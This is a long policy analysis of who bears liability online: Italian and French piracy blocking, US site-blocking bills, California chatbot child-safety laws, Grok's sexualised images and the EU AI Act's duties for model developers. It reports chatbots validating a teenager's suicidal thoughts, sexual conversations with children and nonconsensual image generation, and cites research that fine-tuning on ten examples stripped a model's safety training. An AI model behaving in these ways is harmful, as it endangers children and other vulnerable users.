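*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined IP addresses on security companies' block lists and found that almost half hosted only one domain, so blocking them harms no other site. But the lists covered sources of attacks, not pirate streams, and a pirate has good reason to use a shared address, because blocking it would also block the lawful sites there.

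By October 2026 Italy had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). These totals do not show how many lawful sites were affected. In *piracy shield*, a series of posts highly critical of Italy's blocking system, Masnick and Moody cite academic research that found economic, technical and operational harms.

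### From internet providers to resolvers and VPNs

An Italian fan whose internet provider blocks a domain name can switch to Cloudflare's DNS resolver in about a minute. If the provider blocks the site's IP address, he can use a VPN, which carries his traffic through another company's computers. Each successful block therefore gives rights holders a reason to seek an order against another kind of firm.

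AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million in January 2026 for failing to carry out Piracy Shield blocks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, responded by threatening to withdraw free services from Italian users and remove the company's servers from Italian cities. On 17 July a court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenges to Piracy Shield and upheld the fine. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reports that Cloudflare will appeal. The company argues that Italy violates EU law by letting private parties block lawful content without government oversight or a right of appeal.

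Cloudflare has done better in France. In 2024, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, a Paris court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block pirate sports sites through their DNS resolvers. Cisco withdrew its resolver from the country rather than comply. In 2025 the court extended such orders to five VPN companies. But in October 2026 it refused to penalise Cloudflare for blocking sites through its delivery network but not its resolver, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026).

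Cloudflare can block a site much more precisely than an internet provider can. It can identify which customer's site a visitor has requested, so it can block that site and keep serving the others at the same IP address. If Cloudflare had blocked the pirate stream this way in February 2024, the charity's site would have stayed up. But Cloudflare can do this only for sites that use its delivery network, and during a live match the rights holder also needs it to act quickly.

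### The new American bills

Congress left site blocking alone for more than a decade after SOPA. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would let copyright owners obtain court orders against foreign pirate sites. Each has a lead sponsor who opposed SOPA. Representative Darrell Issa sponsors the American Copyright Protection Act, and Representative Zoe Lofgren leads the DEFEND IP Act with Senator Thom Tillis. The DEFEND IP Act merges two earlier bills by Lofgren and Tillis. PYMNTS credits the Cox decision with prompting the merger, although both earlier bills predated the decision.

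Van der Sar reports in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that DEFEND IP would cover internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and public resolvers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The bill exempts companies that provide only VPNs. Issa's bill covers VPNs with more than 100,000 American users, according to Van der Sar's *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*. DEFEND IP's exemption would leave subscribers an easy way around the blocks, but a VPN company would have trouble limiting a block to Americans because VPNs are meant to hide where their users are.

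The studios' case rests on the fact that an American court can do little to a foreign site operator who ignores it, but can give orders to an American internet provider. Lawyers use the same reasoning to justify gatekeeper liability in other fields. Supporters add that more than 50 democratic countries have similar measures, according to IPWatchdog's *Bipartisan Bill Would Allow Courts to Compel ISP Blocking* (2025).

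There is also some evidence that blocking works. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when British providers blocked 53 pirate sites in 2014, affected users' visits to paid services rose by roughly 7 to 12%. When the providers had blocked only The Pirate Bay two years earlier, people mostly moved to other pirate sites. These findings support the studios' argument, but they also suggest that blocking has to be extensive to be worth doing, and blocking more sites raises the risk of blocking a lawful one by mistake.

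Brandon Butler leads Re:Create, a coalition of library groups, start-ups and civil liberties organisations. Before the merger, his *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* (2026) called blocking by address and domain "fundamentally broken". Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) responds to such criticism by noting that DEFEND IP lets each firm choose the least intrusive method, though this helps only if the firm has a precise method available.

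The bill's stronger safeguard is that a judge must first find that a site is mainly for piracy, then decide whether blocking it is feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome option exists. Italy requires no such hearing before a block. Under the bill, however, the site's operator has only 20 days to respond and will usually not appear, so the judge may hear only from the copyright owner. The internet provider might know that the address is shared, but it has little reason to object, because the bill protects it from liability if it complies in good faith. The charity in a case like Italy's would learn of the order when its site went down. It could then ask the court to change the order, but DEFEND IP offers no compensation, while Issa's bill offers up to $250,000.

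*Oh Look, a New Censorship Tool*, by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, objects that global resolvers cannot, as a rule, limit a block to one country. If so, an American judge could block a site for people in countries where it is legal. Cisco's withdrawal from France suggests that large resolvers can at least roughly locate the source of a request, although answering differently in each country takes extra work.

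Public Knowledge also complains that internet providers would bear most of the cost of blocking, and that smaller providers in poor and rural areas could least afford it. DEFEND IP partly addresses this by letting providers ask copyright owners to cover some of their costs. But its 50,000-subscriber threshold still includes many companies far smaller than Cox.

Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election, so other members would have to reintroduce their proposals.

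## Children and AI chatbots: chatbot companies, app stores and device makers

In the disputes over piracy and social media, the harmful material mostly came from users or other websites. A chatbot produces its own replies, so the company that runs it has a harder time arguing that someone else should be responsible for them.

Many children use companion chatbots, which can keep up a social relationship with a user. Minnesota's attorney general says about half of teenagers use them, while a Common Sense Media survey cited by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services found that nearly three-quarters do. The term covers apps that offer artificial friends, such as Character.AI, and can also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

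### Who could have stepped in

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). In their complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

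OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot. With many other products, one company runs the chatbot and licenses the model from another.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | The whole conversation and the account's history | Replies, memory, time limits, alerts to parents |
| Developer that only licenses its model | Often the text, rarely who typed it | How the model handles talk of suicide in every product that uses it |
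| App store | The account holder's age and the app's rating | Whether anyone can download the app |
| Device maker | The age someone entered at setup, and time spent in the app | Time limits and blocks on the whole app |

Only the chatbot company can both notice that a particular child is in danger and alert someone. It may not know the user is a child, but the app store or device maker might. If it licenses its model from another developer, it may also be unable to fix a fault that the developer could fix for everyone.

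### California's first law

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, puts its duties on the "operator", the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law probably doesn't cover a developer that only licenses its model to operators, because that developer doesn't offer a platform to users.

Every operator must have a procedure to prevent its chatbot from producing suicidal content and to refer users in crisis to a helpline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the child every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

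The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law exempts customer service bots, some bots in video games, and stand-alone voice assistants. The last exemption helps companies that sell smart speakers, such as Amazon and Apple.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Lobbyists for OpenAI and major industry groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told Tech Policy Press that no entity had ever before hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

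The Senate narrowed AB 1064, but Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable because no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then planned a California ballot measure on the issue. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI prepared a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense wanted new bans on what children could use. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to use age assurance, give parents controls and prevent emotional manipulation, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

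OpenAI was thus proposing duties for its own layer. Critics thought it had accepted them to control how strict they were. One critic quoted by LAist pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure if voters approved it. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the measure gave children too little protection and limited families' ability to sue.

OpenAI had decided by 12 February not to go ahead with the ballot measure, according to Fairplay (2026), one of the child-safety groups that had prepared to oppose it. In March, EPIC and others asked the company to withdraw the measure completely. The measure never reached the ballot, but legislators used its framework as the starting point for their next bill.

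### SB 1119

Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) again covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, but it changes what triggers the duty to protect children.

Under SB 243, a company that didn't know a user's age had fewer duties. SB 1119 requires it to determine the user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. These include a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must therefore apply these protections to adults too, and most adults would find them irritating.

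To check a user's age, the chatbot company must first use the signal that AB 1043 created, which comes from the operating system or app store. If that doesn't settle the user's age, the company must use the method in California's law on addictive feeds, which from 2027 requires companies to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. Apple and Google supply information, and the chatbot company does everything else.

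A company that breaks the law can owe up to $5,000 per affected child if it was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. Families can sue over actual harm. A company that bans children, as Character.AI did in late 2025, is exempt from most of the duties but still has to check ages and publish how it does so.

The drafting of SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in operators' duties to children. The bill deletes the child-specific duties in SB 243 but doesn't impose most of its own until 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so operators could have no statutory duty to give children break reminders for the first half of 2027. The suicide-prevention procedure for all users remains in force.

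The law is also hard for a small company such as the tutoring firm to comply with, if its chatbot is sociable enough to count as a companion. The firm must assess the risks to children before it releases a materially changed version. If its supplier updates the underlying model and the tutor becomes more flattering, the firm has to do a new assessment, even though the supplier made the change. The supplier may have the best test results, but SB 1119 doesn't require it to share them.

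Suppliers can still face claims under older law. After fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her proceed with a claim that Google was liable because it had supplied a component of the chatbot and helped to integrate that component. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

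### What the industry asked for

The committee's analysis of the June draft lists the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA among the groups that opposed it unless it was amended. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Character.AI were not listed as supporters or opponents. Their trade groups objected to audits, lawsuits, vague definitions and overlap with SB 243. In the objections recorded in the analysis, no group asked for app stores or device makers to take over the duties. CCIA would have struggled to make that request without upsetting its members Apple and Google.

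The trade groups instead tried to make the duties lighter, and the final law gave them much of what they wanted.

| | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first by 2029 for existing chatbots; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Punitive damages | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No praise out of proportion to the context |
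| Memory of past conversations | Off unless a parent consents | Can be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has safeguards |
| Child at risk | Alert a linked parent within 12 hours | If self-harm is imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |

Lecher wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that companies would have to alert parents when they detected a threat of self-harm. But the law's text lets them offer direct access to a crisis line instead. They have to notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

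OpenAI backed the bill just before it passed. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) endorsed age checks, audits and parental controls. It also argued that memory helps a chatbot spot worrying patterns, and praised legislators for recognising that "AI is not social media." OpenAI had good reason to want chatbots treated separately. On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom also signed a law that makes social media companies either exclude under-16s or remove addictive features for them.

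Legislators amended SB 1119 on the same day as OpenAI's letter, narrowing when families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relies on a Politico report, says Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendment.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier with many of the features that the law requires, so it could comply more cheaply than a competitor that had none of them. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained that audits and risk assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. The exemption from audits until 2032 addresses part of that complaint and makes it less likely that OpenAI backed the law mainly to burden smaller rivals.

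### The GUARD Act and other bills

The leading federal proposal on chatbots, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

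As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill covered anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot. A plaintiff could have argued that the last three words covered an app store, or even a developer that licensed its model to a chatbot company. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the definition to anyone who "makes publicly available" a chatbot. A developer that sells only to businesses can now argue much more convincingly that the bill doesn't cover it, but an app store might still have to argue that it isn't covered. The House version uses the wider wording.

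| Law or bill | Who has the duty | Developer that only licenses its model | What triggers the child-specific duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users | Probably not covered | Knowing that the user is a minor | In force, with the child-specific duties due to end |
| SB 1119 | Whoever makes the chatbot available to users | Probably not covered | An age check, or no check and protection for everyone | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
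| GUARD Act (Senate) | Whoever makes the chatbot publicly available | Probably not covered | For the criminal penalties, knowledge or reckless disregard | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate |

The Senate bill uses a "knowing or recklessly disregarding" standard, according to the law firm Covington. This is stricter than a standard of actual knowledge, because a company that ignores obvious warning signs can't rely on its ignorance.

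Congress has several other chatbot bills. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June to set a national framework for chatbot providers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A July draft from the Office of Senator Husted (2026) uses the same broad definition as the original GUARD Act. EFF opposes a fourth proposal, the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that it would impose the same approach on all parents.

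A Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills in August, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the bills conflict with a House package that several senators call "toothless". In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

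States have moved faster, with legislators introducing nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to Ambrose (2026) of the think tank ITIF, in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Oregon's law, which its governor signed in March, also puts duties on operators, who must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise (BillSponsor, *Oregon Senate Bill 1546*, 2026). Ambrose thinks many of the state bills copy age checks and bans that already failed on social media, and would prefer better parental controls.

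### Guessing a user's age from behaviour

A chatbot company can also estimate age itself. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use it. If it estimates that someone is under 18, it places them in ChatGPT for Teens, according to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). If it misclassifies an adult, they can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

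This method can work on a website, where California's age signal is unavailable, and can detect a child using a parent's account. But it relies on analysing users' behaviour, so it has little data on new users.

OpenAI's August announcement gives no error rates. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 minors. At a 12% error rate, 12,000 minors would get the adult version. If the system also misclassified 5% of adults (an invented figure), 45,000 adults would get the teen version and make up about a third of its users. OpenAI could catch more minors by setting the system to classify more users as under 18, but it would then have to ask more adults for proof of age.

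Estimating age from a selfie doesn't fully solve this. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate software was off by about three years on average, too much to tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old.

Age prediction and the age signal will sometimes conflict. Suppose a fourteen-year-old uses the ChatGPT app on a phone that her mother registered as an adult's, and OpenAI's system estimates that she is a child. A statistical estimate may not be strong enough evidence to override the signal under AB 1043, but the law does not appear to stop OpenAI from giving her the teen version anyway.

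### Meta as a chatbot company

Meta wants app stores to handle age checks and parental consent for Instagram, but it has done more of the safety work itself for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. That October Meta announced parental controls, including summaries of what teenagers discuss with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

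The two positions are compatible, since Meta can get a user's age from the app store and still supervise the conversation. But a parent's consent at the store is much less useful for chatbots. Meta's assistant is built into Instagram, so a father who approves the app also lets his daughter use the chatbot. If a company adds a chatbot to an app he has already approved, the Texas law doesn't necessarily require new consent.

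Meta has campaigned for new duties on app stores, but in August 2025 it announced a political fund to support California candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI.

### Grok and the app stores

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

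On 9 January 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the problem. Both companies' rules prohibit this kind of material. The senators pointed out that a few months earlier, after the Trump administration objected, the companies had quickly removed apps that people used to report sightings of immigration officers.

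Apple and Google left both apps in their stores that month. X restricted image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

Removing the apps would have been a crude remedy, because it would have stopped new downloads but left the apps on phones that already had them, and anyone could still have used Grok on the web. It would also have kept new users from everything else on X, much as blocking a shared internet address blocks lawful websites along with a pirate one. Only xAI and X could stop Grok from making the images without affecting the rest of the service.

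An app store still has considerable leverage, because few companies can do without access to iPhone users. Apple can also quietly reject an app's updates until the developer fixes a problem. But a store chooses when to use this power, and Apple and Google have commercial and political reasons to avoid a public fight with Musk. The senators could only ask, because no federal law required the stores to remove an app over what its AI produced.

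## The EU AI Act: model providers or the companies that use their models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives duties to developers that only license their models to other companies, while California's chatbot laws probably don't. During much of the negotiations over the Act, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that most of the compliance work belonged to the companies that use their models. Campaigners and journalists obtained many of the firms' papers through freedom-of-information requests, so this is the best-documented of the AI cases.

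### A law about uses

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what they were for. Recruitment was on a list of "high-risk" uses, so a company selling software to screen job applicants would have to manage the software's risks, check its training data, document how it worked and make sure a person could overrule it. A company selling a spam filter would have to do almost nothing. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a February 2020 paper in which the Commission judged risk by an application's sector and intended use.

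GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had no particular intended use. It could summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, cites minutes from the Council of the EU in its 2023 report *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. The minutes record that the Commission had seen no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

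The 2021 draft would have applied all of its high-risk requirements to a small firm that turned GPT-3 into a tool for screening applicants, and none to OpenAI. This was probably an oversight, since few companies were selling products built on such models when officials wrote it.

### The French text

In May 2022 France, which held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, proposed duties for general-purpose systems. The text covered systems for tasks such as image and speech recognition, including open-source ones, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. A provider whose system might end up in a high-risk product would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements and check its own compliance. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others said that general-purpose AI should "not be covered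 by the regulation".

By June the text exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

### What the developers argued

Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, had said in April, at a *Politico* event that Google sponsored, that the law needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. In July Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". It added that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk, and that their developers would find several of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

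In an open letter to the Czech government, which took over the Council presidency in July, Microsoft argued that a section on general-purpose AI was unnecessary because nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. On 27 September ten trade associations asked the EU to reject the proposals altogether, in a statement organised and published by BSA (2022), a software industry group. They warned of "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and of harm to open-source developers.

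The developers had a real difficulty, because how to check a model for bias depends on its use. Checking a hiring tool means comparing how it scores men and women with similar careers, while checking a tool that marks exams means comparing its marks for pupils with different first languages. A developer whose model could do both, along with thousands of other tasks, would have to run every such comparison in advance, including for uses nobody had thought of yet. It could avoid this by forbidding all high-risk uses, but then hospitals and schools could not use the model for those purposes even with proper safeguards.

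OpenAI made a subtler argument in a seven-page white paper that it sent to officials in September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the paper. In it, OpenAI agreed that AI that makes hiring decisions should count as high-risk, and said it would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job. It objected mainly to the last condition of the French exemption. It argued that if providers lost the exemption by having reasons to expect misuse, the law could encourage them to "turn a blind eye". OpenAI was right about this, and the actual-knowledge standard gives app makers the same reason not to find out which of their users are children.

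Under OpenAI's proposed remedy, a provider would keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. OpenAI's account of its own practices in the same paper suggests that it already met these conditions. Even a provider that found widespread misuse could remain exempt if its countermeasures were reasonable.

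The American government took the developers' side. Its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argued that suppliers may have "limited visibility" of how customers use their systems, so managing the risks would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible. The paper, which Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) dates to 24 October, asked the EU to separate the duties of a system's original manufacturer from those of the companies that build high-risk products with it. It also recommended deleting two articles if they would force suppliers to share trade secrets with other companies. If the EU had granted both requests, a firm selling a hiring tool would have had the duties but no right to some of the information it needed to carry them out.

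### What the small companies replied

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, many of which use large models over the internet and never see how the developers made them. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the alliance went through the high-risk requirements article by article. It argued that its members could not examine the original training data, write full technical documentation, build accuracy into a model that someone else had trained, or guarantee that the developer had managed risks properly. They would depend entirely on the developer's good faith.

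The alliance also argued that it would cost less for a handful of developers to each do the work once than for potentially hundreds of smaller companies to repeat it. As in the school districts example, this holds only for work that is the same for every customer.

The alliance asked for duties to be moved away from its own members, just as Google had asked for them to be moved away from itself. Each side was mostly right, but about different tasks. Only the developer can examine the model's training data, and only the firm selling the hiring tool knows that it has to compare the scores of men and women applying for the same job.

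Both sides said they spoke for small business. The alliance's secretary general told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the BSA statement, and that the alliance had advised them against it. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the statement. It says its sponsors have no vote on its positions. The group also said, correctly, that the French text would have covered many European start-ups.

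### ChatGPT arrives

The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would first spend at least a year and a half consulting and studying which ones. Corporate Europe Observatory saw the delay as a win for the technology companies. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), the German digital industry association Bitkom still opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all and preferred to guarantee cooperation between suppliers and the companies that build on their products.

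OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council's decision. Within months, politicians who had never heard of general-purpose models were using ChatGPT. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

Lobbyists also met members of the European Parliament, who had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI by mid-January 2023, including 28 with Google, 18 with the consumer organisation BEUC and 14 with Microsoft. The true number was higher, because most members did not have to report their meetings. The political groups disagreed about how to regulate systems without a fixed use. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat all of them as high-risk, while the liberal Renew group wanted to require only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the original provider.

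In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex texts without human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 67 reported meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year up to October. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk.

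The Parliament dropped the idea. The position it adopted in June created a separate category, "foundation models", whose providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. The Parliament also left out an amendment, opposed by OpenAI, that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text could pass for a person's.

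### Resistance from Paris, Berlin and Rome

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in private. Google wrote in September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". About 15 associations made a similar request that month, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). Meta sent governments a 134-page table, laid out like the negotiators' working document, with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

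In October the negotiators considered a top tier with stricter duties for the most capable models. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft accepted the approach and asked them to regulate only that tier. Google wanted them to reject the tier, and compared the plan to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

The most serious threat to the duties came from European governments. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who now advised Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

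The small companies in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had conflicting interests, because some were customers of large models and others hoped to build their own. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the alliance welcomed lighter rules for start-ups but wanted outside assessors to check the largest models, because their developers would otherwise pass compliance on to small customers. Amnesty International warned that the three governments were endangering the whole law, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*.

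The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have documentation and transparency duties, and providers of the most powerful models would also have to manage "systemic" risks. Open-source models below the top tier were exempt from most of the documentation duties, which helped Mistral. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

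### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm in Lyon takes a large model from an American developer and trains it further on 100,000 old job applications. It then sells a tool that ranks applicants to a supermarket chain. The Act gives each of the three companies a different role.

| | Model developer | Lyon firm | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
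| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53); for the most powerful models, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Risk management, data checks, documentation, accuracy, a design that allows human oversight, and a conformity assessment | Follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, keep its logs, and tell workers and applicants about it |
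| Duties apply from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 | December 2027 |

Article 53 addresses the small companies' complaint. The developer must tell the Lyon firm the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected that data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer must provide this information without being asked. The developer must also keep fuller documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

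Article 55 applies if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties do little for a woman whom the Lyon firm's tool ranks unfairly low, because they mainly concern dangers on a much larger scale.

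Suppose the tool marks her down for a two-year career gap, which she spent looking after a baby. The Lyon firm should have caught this, because it has to check its tool for bias. It can do so without seeing inside the model, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. If the original model is at fault, the firm can retrain it, correct the scores or change supplier. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs. But Article 53 does not oblige the developer to repair the model, so the European DIGITAL SME Alliance got about half of what it wanted.

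### How a customer becomes a provider

The Lyon firm is a provider because it sells a high-risk system under its own name. Article 25 can turn the supermarket chain into one too, in three ways:

- It puts its own name on the Lyon firm's tool. A contract can still divide the work differently between the two companies.
- It substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it on its own past hiring decisions.
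- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk. If its personnel department buys a general office chatbot and sets it up to rank applicants, the chain takes on a manufacturer's duties.

The last of these can apply to a company that has never thought of itself as a developer. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exception is a remnant of the French exemption. It is narrower than the version OpenAI wanted in 2022, since it removes only the duty to help, but a provider can claim it without assessing misuse.

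A company that modifies an existing model can also become the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, which brings the duties in Article 53 and possibly Article 55. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this normally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

The Lyon firm is far below this threshold. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The firm's 100,000 applications contain about 1,000 tokens each, and it trains on them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. Computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the firm uses about 6 × 10^20 operations. The threshold is 10^25, nearly 17,000 times as much. If the firm doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it, the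 threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expected few current modifications to make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. A company that does become one normally has to document only its own changes and new training data. Either way, it remains the provider of its hiring tool. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer keeps the model duties when another firm builds the model into a system, while the other firm takes on the duties for the system.

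Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone who does this to an open model and publishes the result may not use enough computing power to count as the provider of a new model. They may not count as the provider of a high-risk system either, unless the result is for a high-risk use. The rule is also looser for bigger models. In the Lyon example, a company could use almost 10^25 operations to change the model, nearly enough to put a new model into the top tier, without becoming the provider of the changed model.

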